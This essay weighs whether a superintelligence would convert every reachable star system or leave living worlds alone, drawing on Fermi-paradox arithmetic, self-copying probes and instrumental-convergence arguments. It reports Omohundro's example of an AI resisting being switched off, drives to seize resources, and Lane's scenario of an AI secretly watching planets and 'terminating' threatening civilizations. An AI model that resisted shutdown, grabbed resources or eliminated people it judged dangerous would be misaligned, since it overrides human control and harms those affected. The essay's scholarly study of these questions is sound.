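# Why an advanced AI might leave other star systems alone: information, history and the Fermi paradox

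## The question, the terms and the timescales

A superintelligence is an artificial agent that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, astronomers and computer scientists have written a good deal about what one might do if it could travel between the stars. Many of them expect it to become a galaxy-converting AI, which spreads from system to system and turns most of the matter and energy there into computers or whatever else serves its ends. A minority expect restraint, meaning that the AI would leave some or all of the systems within its reach unconverted. They usually argue that living worlds supply knowledge the AI could not generate itself (the information argument) and that contact or conversion would cut short an independent line of development (the history argument).

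The Milky Way is about ten billion years old and has around a hundred billion stars, yet nothing seems to have converted the Solar System. Without that observation, this whole topic would be speculation. Would a superintelligence that could take every star system do so? And is the untouched state of ours evidence either way? The second question depends heavily on how long it takes to fill a galaxy, which people can at least calculate.

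### Terms

Many writers expect conversion because of instrumental goals, which are things an agent wants because they help with whatever else it wants. Money is an instrumental goal for many people. A surgeon saving for a clinic and a gambler saving for a trip to Macau have different plans, but both want money. For an AI, the obvious candidates are energy and raw material, and a star system has a lot of both.

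In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations by the power they consume. A Type II civilization can harness the energy its own star radiates, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts (quoted in Ćirković 2016), for example by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the star. A Type III civilization has energy on the scale of its whole galaxy, and Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) gives his figure, equivalent to 4 × 10³⁷ watts. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) puts humanity's own supply at around 10¹³ watts. Capturing all the Sun's light would multiply that by about 40 trillion, and capturing the whole galaxy's light would multiply it by another hundred billion. The scale doesn't specify which stars supply the power, so an AI that ran on 99 of every 100 stars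 in its galaxy would effectively be Type III and still leave a billion systems untouched.

The standard vehicle for reaching those stars in this literature is the von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that would build copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine could in theory build anything, including a copy of itself, from a program and raw materials.

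The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that aliens or their machines should be here or visible and the lack of any sign of them. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reviewed letters from people who had lunch with the physicist Enrico Fermi at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked where everybody was. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. None of the letters mentions him doubting that aliens exist. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, after someone else had published the argument it now refers to.

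### Hart's argument

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astronomer Michael Hart starts from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he labels Fact A. If such beings had arisen elsewhere in the galaxy, he reasons, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, as humans colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concludes that they do not exist. He knew that this argument was incomplete, so most of the paper argues against other explanations of Fact A.

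Hart uses a rough energy estimate to answer the objection that travel between stars is too hard. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of light speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc², and he assumes that only a third of this becomes kinetic energy. Setting that third equal to the ship's kinetic energy gives F = 2.14 M, so a ship with the fuel to reach cruising speed has 3.14 times the mass of the ship alone. It must also carry the fuel for slowing down, which multiplies the mass by 3.14 again, so the total at departure is a little under 10 M. Hart calls that modest. The estimate is far from a design, but it shows that the energy requirement is not absurd.

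Hart thinks it is possible in principle that aliens exist but have not had time to reach us, though it would be a remarkable coincidence. He imagines expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, whose colonies then send out expeditions of their own. With no pause between trips, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of light speed and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes, the total roughly doubles. Hart rounds this up to two million years, about 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age. For aliens to still be on their way, the first spacefaring species would have had to take about 5,000 of these intervals to appear, and humanity would have had to follow within one more.

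Extraterrestrials may have visited Earth and left, perhaps long ago. Hart replies that this would not explain why no others have since come and stayed.

Another possibility is that aliens could come to Earth but choose not to. Restraint is an explanation of this kind, and Hart's examples include the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens keep the Earth as a kind of wildlife preserve. He replies that a choice explains Fact A only if every species in the galaxy makes it and keeps to it throughout its history. This uniformity objection is the paper's hardest argument for believers in restraint to answer. It is also the least quantitative, because it rests on a judgement about how much minds differ.

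The 650,000-year figure comes from Hart's paper, published five years before the physicist Frank Tipler's. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) quotes the passage with Hart's page number, but *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (Williams, 2023) credits Tipler. The figure applies to colonists, not von Neumann probes. Hart mentions robots in only one sentence, as possible crew for ships carrying frozen zygotes.

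### Tipler's machines

Tipler replaced the colonists with self-copying machines, a version much closer to what a superintelligence might do. In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan printing of a 1980 English paper, he begins by arguing that any species able to communicate with other stars will have rockets at least as good as ours. Within about a century, he argues, it will also have computers good enough to run a self-reproducing machine of human-level intelligence. The species sends one of these machines by rocket to a nearby star. There it mines asteroids, comets and other debris to build copies of itself and the rocket, which go on to the next stars and repeat the process.

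The sender pays only for the first few probes. Tipler estimated that launching three slow probes would be enough to ensure one success, at a cost of about three billion dollars, a tenth of what the Apollo programme cost. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his point that the remaining stars get their probes "with no further expense to the original species". The process would continue even if that species died out, provided the machines were already on their way.

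He calculated the time per step by adding the travel time between stars to the time a machine needs to copy itself. With stars five light years apart, probes at a twentieth of light speed and 100 years for copying, each step takes 200 years and the frontier advances 0.025 light years a year. At that rate, the probes would fill the galaxy in four million years. For his main argument he assumed only the rockets of his own day, which could reach about 0.0003 of light speed by swinging past Jupiter and the Sun, and got 300 million years. His later *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) lowers the estimate for present rockets to 100 million years.

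The same calculation works for other speeds. Crossing a disc 100,000 light years wide takes 20,000 steps of five light years each. The crossing time in years is therefore 20,000 × (5/v + t), where v is the speed as a fraction of light speed and t is the pause at each star in years.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Pause at each star | Time from rim to rim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 1 million years |
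| 0.1 | 100 years | 3 million years |
| 0.05 | 100 years | 4 million years |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 12 million years |
| 0.01 | 10,000 years | 210 million years |
| 0.0003 | negligible | 330 million years |

Hart's 650,000 years is shorter than the time in the top row because it corresponds to 65,000 light years, which fits his wording that "most of" the galaxy would be traversed. All of the times are somewhat low, since real routes would zigzag and some probes would fail, but this hardly matters when the slowest entry is about 3 per cent of the galaxy's age. For the crossing to take ten billion years, every step would have to take half a million years, of which travel at a hundredth of light speed would account for only 500.

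The number of stars matters less than one might think, because copying is exponential. After 37 doublings, one probe becomes more than a hundred billion. By contrast, *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) cites an earlier simulation in which 8 probes that could not reproduce, each carrying 8 smaller ones, took 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the galaxy.

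If filling a galaxy takes so little time compared with its age, half-filled galaxies should be rare. Kuiper and Morris (1977) likewise concluded in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* that, assuming travel at a tenth of light speed, the galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized.

### How much the arithmetic can carry

William Newman and Carl Sagan reached a much longer estimate in 1981. They modelled colonization as a slow diffusion driven by population pressure, and found that a civilization with no population growth could need around ten billion years. Wright and colleagues think this is a mistake and put the maximum below one billion. The dispute may not matter much for machines. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, distinguishes a biological species that gradually settles inviting worlds from self-copying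 probes that spread indifferently, and an AI looks much more like the probes.

Other steps in the argument are weaker. The fastest probes humans have sent out of the Solar System travel at roughly a ten-thousandth of light speed. Wright and colleagues note that they would need about 100,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest stars, and their power would run out long before then. A machine that still works after thousands of years in space and then builds a factory from an asteroid is an extrapolation. Gray adds that the argument depends on the premises that interstellar travel is feasible, that the galaxy would fill quickly, that the Earth would be among the colonized worlds, and that the colonized state would last for many millions of years. He concludes that there is no paradox, only a *reductio ad absurdum* with unproven premises. That seems right as a point of logic, though an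 argument that falls short of proof can still make its conclusion more likely. Restraint would make the premise about the Earth false, because an AI could be everywhere else in the galaxy and still have left this system alone.

Tipler remarks in passing that spacefaring species could agree to build colonies only around stars without inhabited planets. He doesn't think this helps the case for aliens, because probes would probably have arrived when Earth had only single-celled life. They would have had no reason to hide, he says, and the asteroid belt would now be full of their debris. This assumes that the probes' makers cared about hiding only from intelligent neighbours. An AI that valued microbial worlds for their own history, or for what it could learn from them, would have had a reason to disturb them as little as possible from the start, but crossing times don't show whether such an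 AI is likely.

Fact A is fairly weak evidence that nothing ever visited the solar system. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that probes one to ten metres across could be sitting in the asteroid belt or some other stable orbit without anyone having noticed. Fact A is, however, very strong evidence that nothing ever took the planets apart or enclosed the Sun.

Kipping recently extended the argument beyond the Milky Way. In his model, each galaxy has a small constant chance λ per unit of time of launching a wave of self-propagating technology, which spreads in all directions at speed u. If space were not expanding, the expected number of waves to have reached a given galaxy after a time T would be (π/3)nλu³T⁴, where n is the number of galaxies per unit volume. Because this number grows with the fourth power of time, even very rare launches can be enough to fill many galaxies. Once expansion is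 included, waves travelling at a tenth of light speed would fill half of all galaxies by today if about one galaxy in a million ever launched one, assuming launches were possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If the earliest launches came at 7.3 billion years, the required fraction would be one in 240,000. With the earlier start and waves travelling close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

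The model is deliberately simple, and its strength depends on the assumption that a region no longer produces observers once the wave has passed. That is reasonable for an AI that converts whole galaxies, but a restrained AI could pass through and leave observers behind, so their existence would be little evidence of whether the wave had come. The model makes distance a weaker explanation for why we still exist if superintelligences arise now and then and convert everything. Anyone who believes they do has to hold that such AIs are extraordinarily rare or very recent, or that we live in one of the remaining gaps.

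That leaves three broad answers. Superintelligences may convert everything they can reach, in which case none has come near, possibly because humanity is the first technological species in this part of the universe. They may exist well within range of the Solar System but leave it alone. Or the apparent emptiness of the sky may be misleading for some other reason, such as an unidentified barrier to travel, machines too inconspicuous to notice, or the fact that only unconverted places contain observers.

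## Why a superintelligence might take every star system it can reach

People who expect a superintelligence to take everything it can reach usually argue from instrumental goals, mainly acquiring energy and raw material. The argument applies even to an AI that is neither greedy nor hostile, because a mundane goal can also require these resources.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that self-improving systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He assumes that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it will resist being switched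 off. More computers would improve its game, so it will try to get them. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost any goal, and the robot's goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts while collecting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his website, adds that an agent has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

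In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). A superintelligence could, for example, care only about the digits of pi. This thesis is meant to counter the objection that a superintelligence would be too wise to dismantle a galaxy for its resources. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued on this basis that the default outcome of building a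 superintelligence is an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom gives two reasons why it would be a mistake to assume that an AI with no rivals would stop expanding once it had a comfortable amount of computing power. Mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences, so the AI would not run out of uses for them. Spreading to other stars would also take very few of the AI's resources, for the reason Tipler gave, and Bostrom thinks a single successful probe would be enough to colonise a large part of the observable universe. He expects a sphere of infrastructure to grow at some fraction of light speed until the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of reach.

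He does add, in brackets, that he assumes those regions contain no intelligent life. The argument is strongest for lifeless systems, where an AI has little to lose by taking everything.

### Goals with no stopping point

Suppose the value V that an AI places on its resources R is proportional to them, so that V = kR for some constant k. This fits an AI that wants as many paperclips or happy minds as possible. If a star supplies resources r and reaching it reduces V by c, the trip is worthwhile whenever kr is greater than c. This condition doesn't depend on how many stars the AI already owns, so if the second star was worth the trip, the hundred-billionth is too, as long as it supplies the same resources and is no harder to reach.

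Even an AI with a limited goal could have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. It makes them, but it can't be certain that it counted correctly and that each one meets the specification. Suppose it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and each round of checking cuts the remaining chance tenfold. After ten rounds the chance is one in ten trillion, and an eleventh round would still reduce it. An agent that maximizes expected value, and has nothing more valuable to do, keeps checking and acquiring resources to check with. Likewise, an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to work out how best to run the planet and to defend it.

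As Bostrom acknowledges, this argument works only if the agent doesn't have to give up anything it cares about to get the extra resources. In the example, the eleventh round is worth less than a ten-trillionth of the original goal. If the AI placed even that much value on leaving a living world alone, it would have a reason to stop there. So a limited goal can lead to unlimited expansion, but a very weak competing preference could prevent it. An AI with V = kR would stop only for a competing preference worth as much to it as a whole star.

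An AI that discounts the future might still fill its own galaxy. Gains from distant stars are worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would later use to send probes there. Suppose it values a benefit 1 per cent less for each year of delay. A probe crossing five light years at a twentieth of light speed takes 100 years, so the new star is worth 37 per cent of what it would be worth immediately. If that still exceeds the value of the resources the probe uses, the AI launches it, and the same calculation applies at every later frontier. The AI might never leave its galaxy, however, because a delay of 2.5 million years in reaching Andromeda would wipe out any conceivable gain.

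### Eternity in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) gave the physical side of the argument its most detailed treatment in *Eternity in six hours*. They asked what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy that could ever be reached from here. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. Bacteria and acorns already build copies of themselves, so the first assumption allows for small self-copying machines. The second means that the size of a job matters little as long as there is energy for it.

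The energy comes from a Dyson swarm built out of Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, dig up material and launch it into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes more solar collectors. These beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the system turns a third of the captured sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is suitable for collectors, and that processing material and moving it into position takes five years. On those assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about as much as the Sun emits in 80 minutes, so nearly all of the 31 years is spent building enough collectors to capture that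 output. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at the planet's present distance from the Sun, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than a mirror needs to be.

They assume a payload of 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms. This is the most speculative number in the design. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, while a detailed probe design from 1980 had a self-copying part of 500 tonnes, which they use as an upper limit.

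A fixed launcher accelerates the probe, so the probe only has to carry fuel for stopping, but that fuel still makes up almost all of its mass. To brake from speed v, the probe needs a ratio of starting mass to final mass of exp[artanh(v/c)/w], where c is the speed of light and w is the rocket's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. For fission, they take w to be about 0.04. Stopping from half of light speed then requires a ratio of about a million, so a probe with a 30-gram payload has a starting mass of 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35. The fourth option in the table has no braking rocket and relies on the expansion of space to slow the probe down, so it suits only the most distant galaxies.

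| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy | Same, with a 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5 | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8 | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
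| None | 1 kg | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times are calculated for a whole swarm working on nothing else, with half of its power ending up in the probes. Each galaxy gets two of the slower probes or 40 of the fastest, which need more spares because a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe at 99 per cent of light speed. The probes fly to their target galaxies without stopping at nearer ones. On arrival they build another swarm and launch a second wave of probes at the surrounding stars.

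By the same method, an AI with one Dyson swarm would need little of the swarm's energy to send a payload to every star in the Milky Way. For a trip at a twentieth of light speed, a 30-gram payload and its fission rocket would together weigh about 106 grams at launch. Sending one to each of the 250 billion stars that Armstrong and Sandberg count in the galaxy would use about a twentieth of a second of the swarm's output. With 500-tonne payloads, it would use nine days of output.

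Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as much large dust, the number of probes needed for one to survive the longest journey at top speed would rise from about 31 to about 31¹⁰, or nearly a million billion. They say that travel beyond the local group of galaxies would then be problematic. Dust matters less for trips between neighbouring stars at low speed. A more basic doubt is whether a probe that light could run a factory, or would still work after so long in space. The times in the 500-tonne column are still tiny by astronomical standards, so using a heavier probe would ease the first doubt, but not the second.

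They also calculate how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. The number is about 2.6 million if the probes set out two billion years ago at half of light speed, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed.

An AI would also need a reason to go. Armstrong and Sandberg point to factions that wish to settle space or escape their rulers, rulers who wish to stop them, insurance against disasters, and the fear that someone else will get there first. Like Hart, they think it implausible that everyone would hold back. But an AI could act on several of these motives by keeping a presence in each system without using it up. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that sit unobtrusively everywhere to stop others from expanding. An AI could do this with a few grams of machinery per system and convert only a handful of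 stars for power. So the paper makes a strong case that reaching every system would take few resources, but a much weaker one that whoever did it would then convert everything.

### What one star buys

Physics allows a rough estimate of what an AI that wants computation would give up by leaving a star alone. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts could therefore power about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures every second. Armstrong and Sandberg use 100 terabytes as a reasonable figure for the connections in a human brain. The Sun's output would be enough to overwrite that much memory more than 10³² times a second.

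Real computers use far more energy than this, and even an ideal one has to get rid of its heat. A swarm at Mercury's distance that radiated the Sun's whole output from its outer surface would sit at about 630 K, which halves the number of erasures. To stay at 300 K, the swarm would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 K it could erase ten times as many bits, but its radius would have to be a hundred times larger. Because lower temperatures allow more erasures, some writers think an AI might wait for a colder universe before doing most of its computing. The limit applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer, which computes without discarding information, could in principle do more with each joule, though it would still need to erase something whenever it corrected errors.

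An AI with V = kR gives up about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, for billions of years, each time it leaves a Sun-like star alone. To justify sparing a system for what it can learn there, the knowledge must be worth more than those erasures. This is a demanding standard, although an AI with a hundred billion other stars would lose only a tiny fraction of its total.

### Selection, morality and self-defence

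In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) argues that natural selection, moral value and self-defence would push civilizations outward. Naudé calls this the galactic colonization imperative.

Natural selection may favour civilizations that expand. This doesn't depend on what most AIs want, because those that stay at home leave most of the galaxy to the others. The argument is therefore a version of the uniformity objection that adds a mechanism. Selection is strongest when colonies found colonies over many generations and the greediest get furthest. Armstrong and Sandberg think direct launches would weaken it, because at most two steps would separate the original culture from any of its descendants. They also think this would make it easier for one civilization to keep the same motives everywhere. If so, the first AI to spread could set a policy for an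 entire region, possibly one of restraint.

The moral case for expanding comes from Bostrom's estimate, which Naudé quotes, that each century of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. Someone who thinks that more good lives are always better should find this a powerful reason to expand. If most systems are empty, it is a weaker reason to convert inhabited planets, because nearly all of those lives could be lived elsewhere.

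Of the three motives, self-defence is the worst for living worlds. The argument is that even a peaceful species should expect an aggressive one to evolve somewhere, and should occupy nearby star systems first. An AI worried about future rivals would focus on the planets where they could evolve, so it might take a living system immediately and leave a dead one for later.

Naudé warns that all this may reflect human bias. Evolution taught humans to treat strangers as threats and competitors, and AIs would have a different past. He mentions that advanced AIs might cooperate with or avoid each other, and might explore by remote sensing instead of travelling. He also has to explain why nobody has come here yet. One of his answers is that grabby aliens, civilizations that expand quickly, haven't reached us.

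### Diminishing returns

The most direct reply to these arguments is that an AI would stop wanting extra resources, or at least gain very little from them. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, counts returns as diminishing only if they grow more slowly than every root of the resources (the square root, the cube root, the hundredth root and so on). Returns that grow logarithmically therefore count as diminishing, but returns that grow as the square root do not.

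He gives several examples. Studies of income find that human well-being rises roughly with its logarithm. Research seems to become less productive as people put more into it. Hard computational problems behave the same way by definition. For instance, each extra bit of key length doubles the work of breaking a code by trying every key, so an AI that went from one star to a hundred billion could break keys only about 37 bits longer in the same time. The benefit of backups is also limited. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one half, ten attempts already give a 99.9 per cent chance.

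An AI with logarithmic returns would lose very little by sparing stars. If its value rises with the logarithm of the number of stars it owns, then leaving alone half of a galaxy of a hundred billion stars means giving up less than 3 per cent of what it would gain by expanding from one star to all of them. An AI whose value is proportional to its resources (V = kR) would lose half.

In both the backup formula and the 32-paperclip example, each addition raises the probability by less, but the probability never quite reaches certainty. Bostrom expected expansion to continue even under steeply declining returns, because the resources needed to take each extra star would keep falling too. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't explain why an AI would leave the galaxy unconverted. It would also need a reason not to take the next star. Vallstrom thinks cooperation provides one, because AIs would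 be subject to the same evolutionary pressure towards cooperation as living things, and a cooperative AI would want a good reason before doing anything with such a large impact.

That seems possible, which is all Vallstrom claims, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of it concerns humans, whose well-being may level off because of how human brains work. An AI that values only the number of paperclips has no such ceiling. Mixed goals are also a problem. Suppose an AI's value is a ln R + bR, with b extremely small. Another unit of resources is worth a/R + b, so once R is larger than a/b, the second term contributes more of that worth than the first, and the AI behaves as if it wanted only paperclips. For diminishing returns to explain why we see no sign of expansion, every part of the goals of every expanding AI would have to level off, or something else would have to restrain the AIs whose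 goals don't.

### Does expansion follow from rationality?

Some philosophers doubt that convergence follows from rationality. In a draft called *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its basic desires were chosen at random. If Bostrom is right, such an agent should lean towards the instrumental goals on his list. Gallow concludes that we should give no better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its survival, improve its thinking, advance its technology or gather resources, which make up most of that list. He does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later.

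For every desire an AI could have to fill the galaxy with computers, there is an opposite desire to have no computers in it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Rationality concerns how an agent pursues its desires, so assuming that an AI is rational doesn't show which of these two desires is more common.

One objection is that Gallow's models don't include any actions that resemble gathering resources, so they can't show whether agents would favour them. There is also a counting argument for converting systems. Suppose leaving a system alone leads to one outcome, while converting it lets the AI choose among 99. If the AI's favourite is equally likely to be any of the hundred, it will want to convert the system 99 times out of 100. But this depends on treating "left alone" as a single outcome, when a living planet has an enormous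 number of possible futures. An AI that leaves a system alone can also convert it later, but it can't bring back a biosphere it has destroyed. A preference for keeping options open is therefore a good reason to put a probe in every system, but it gives the AI little reason to convert the ones with life.

The larger problem with assuming random desires is that nobody would build an AI that way. Developers want machines that get things done, and goals about producing or achieving something probably do benefit from resources more often than randomly chosen ones. Much of the convergence argument therefore still holds, but it now depends on a guess about which goals AIs will have, particularly whether some are open-ended and whether any give an AI a reason to leave worlds alone. Bostrom allowed for some of this, noting that an AI might have a final value that rules out certain technologies, or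 a binding commitment not to develop them. He also noted that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

This criticism also applies to the information argument for restraint, which treats knowledge as an instrumental goal that almost any AI would have. Bostrom includes knowledge in his own case as part of better thinking, and Gallow finds no bias toward better thinking. If we can't assume that a superintelligence would want more energy, we also can't assume that it would want to know more about a distant biosphere.

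In the standard model, which Bostrom describes, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of an agent's best decisions. This is never negative, but it is zero if the information will never change a decision. An AI that only wanted digits of pi could use the Sun's output every second, but most facts about life on Earth would be worth nothing to it.

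## Why it might prize new information more than extra computing power

Defenders of the information argument have to explain why even an AI that only wants digits of pi would care about living worlds. They usually answer that the AI can't tell in advance which facts will matter, and that living worlds contain the most facts it couldn't work out for itself.

### Lane's dual-goals hypothesis

William Lane gives the most detailed version of this answer in *Self-Preservation and Information*. He writes about advanced extraterrestrial civilizations, which may or may not be artificial. He assumes little about them except that each acts as a single, intelligent agent, so his reasoning should also apply to a superintelligence.

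Like Omohundro and Bostrom, he starts from the claim that any such agent will want to survive and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goals. He argues that information is the main resource other star systems have to offer, because an agent can compress it and send it using very little energy. Materials would not be worth fetching, because moving them between stars would take more energy than mining, recycling or manufacturing a substitute at home.

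Sending data between stars takes far less energy than sending matter. A kilogram moving at a hundredth of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹² joules, or 1.25 million kilowatt-hours, and stopping it takes more energy. If the AI instead sent data by infrared laser between two kilometre-wide mirrors ten light years apart, only about one photon in 15 billion would hit the receiving mirror. If each of those photons carried one bit, sending 100 terabytes (the figure Armstrong and Sandberg use for the connections in a human brain) would still take less than one kilowatt-hour.

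In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, a later version of the argument, Lane (2025) thinks most of the valuable information is on living planets. A star is a fairly simple system, and an advanced civilization could predict most of what it does from theory. A biosphere results from a much longer and more complicated chain of events, and a technological society from one that is longer and more complicated still. Lane's example is Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his socks and coat. On a planet without hooked seeds, perhaps nobody would ever think of it. A living planet also keeps producing new information. Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees for 60 years, and Lane thinks an ancient civilization might consider two thousand years of studying one planet very brief.

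Lane can use this to answer the example of the AI that cares only about pi. That AI would still have to survive, and it could never be certain that its physics was complete or that no rival had discovered something it had missed. Studying how technological societies develop would help it predict its rivals. An AI with almost any goal would therefore find some facts about living worlds useful.

That seems right, but it covers much less than Lane wants, because an AI worried about rivals has no obvious use for their music. For the rest, he relies on curiosity, a demand for information that has no immediate use. He thinks any complex system needs curiosity to survive in the real world. His main support for this is a review of the neuroscience of curiosity, but an AI might be able to calculate how much exploring was worthwhile instead of feeling curious.

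### Collecting the information

An AI might be able to collect this information from a distance. Michael Lampton's *Information-driven societies and Fermi's paradox* (2013) argues that civilizations motivated by information might rely on remote sensing, which would make fleets of probes unnecessary and resolve the Fermi paradox. But a visible-light telescope array would have to be about 50 million kilometres wide to see details one metre across on a planet ten light years away. A superintelligence might be able to build one, but it still couldn't read a genome from that far away. Lane prefers probes because they can take samples, listen to local communications and respond quickly to a threat.

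He imagines two kinds of probe. Observation probes settle near lifeless bodies that supply energy and raw material, and each watches a sphere with a radius of 100 light years. When one of them detects a promising or worrying planet, it sends a planetary probe to look more closely, ideally before a technological civilization appears there. If the observation probes started near the centre of the galaxy and spread at an average of a hundredth of light speed, they would reach the edge of the disc, 50,000 light years away, in 5 million years. At a thousandth of light speed, they would take 50 million years.

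The preprint's times are correct, but its number of probes is too small. Lane assumes 50 initial probes, each of which can build ten more, and says that three rounds of copying would fill the disc. Those rounds produce 500, then 5,000, then 50,000 new probes, or about 55,000 in total. The disc has an area of about 7.9 billion square light years, and a sphere with a radius of 100 light years covers about 31,400 square light years. A single layer of spheres therefore needs about 250,000 probes, which takes a fourth round. The disc is also thicker than one layer. If it is 1,000 light years thick, its volume equals that of nearly two million spheres, so filling it takes a fifth round.

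This hardly matters to the argument, because each extra round multiplies the number of probes by ten. The 2025 paper refers to hundreds of thousands of probes, which fits the corrected figure for a single layer. Even if half a million probes each used up a star system, they would take only one in 200,000 of the galaxy's stars. Like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, they could leave nearly all of the galaxy unconverted.

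Lane's civilization isn't benevolent. An AI that behaved as Lane expects would spare a living world only until that world looked dangerous. A planetary probe first judges how dangerous its target is. If the planet seems safe, the probe gathers information in secret, partly because contact would make that information less distinctive. If the inhabitants advance so far that their danger outweighs what the civilization can learn from them, "the threat would be terminated", in Lane's words. The 2025 paper defines termination as whatever removes the threat, which may or may not mean extinction.

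A very small risk could be enough to make an AI stop studying a planet. Suppose the AI expects to survive for another billion years, and studying the planet provides 1 per cent of everything it values in a year. Its future is then worth 100 billion times what it gains from a year of study. If it would lose nothing else by stopping, it should stop once the planet adds more than one chance in 100 billion per year of destroying the AI. A world of microbes could stay below that limit for billions of years, but a world building its own superintelligence probably could not. Lane thinks humans may build a superintelligence within a decade. He argues that humanity's survival so far fits his hypothesis, because we aren't yet a danger to any extraterrestrial civilization.

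A more basic gap in Lane's argument is that a galaxy-converting AI wouldn't have to bring any materials home. If it wants paperclips, it can make them wherever there is metal, and a paperclip near a distant star counts as much as one near its own. Lane replies that human governments never ran large colonization programmes for the colonists' benefit, and that an advanced civilization would have little to gain from distant colonies. They might drift apart and become enemies, and an attacker who found one could probably find the rest. These are good reasons for a civilization attached to its home, but weaker ones for an AI that can pursue its goal equally well anywhere.

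Even an AI that stayed at home could convert a distant star into computers and have the results sent back. A bit of computed output is no harder to transmit than a bit about a biosphere, so easy transmission doesn't show that a living world is worth more than the computers an AI could build from it. The information argument also depends on living worlds providing something that computing can't.

### Learning as compression

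One online discussion of AI treats learning as compression. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which the data can be recovered. Someone memorizing a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can remember the rule instead, and can then also predict the next digit. A scientific theory does the same for observations. Newton's laws and a few starting positions replace a huge table of where the planets have been.

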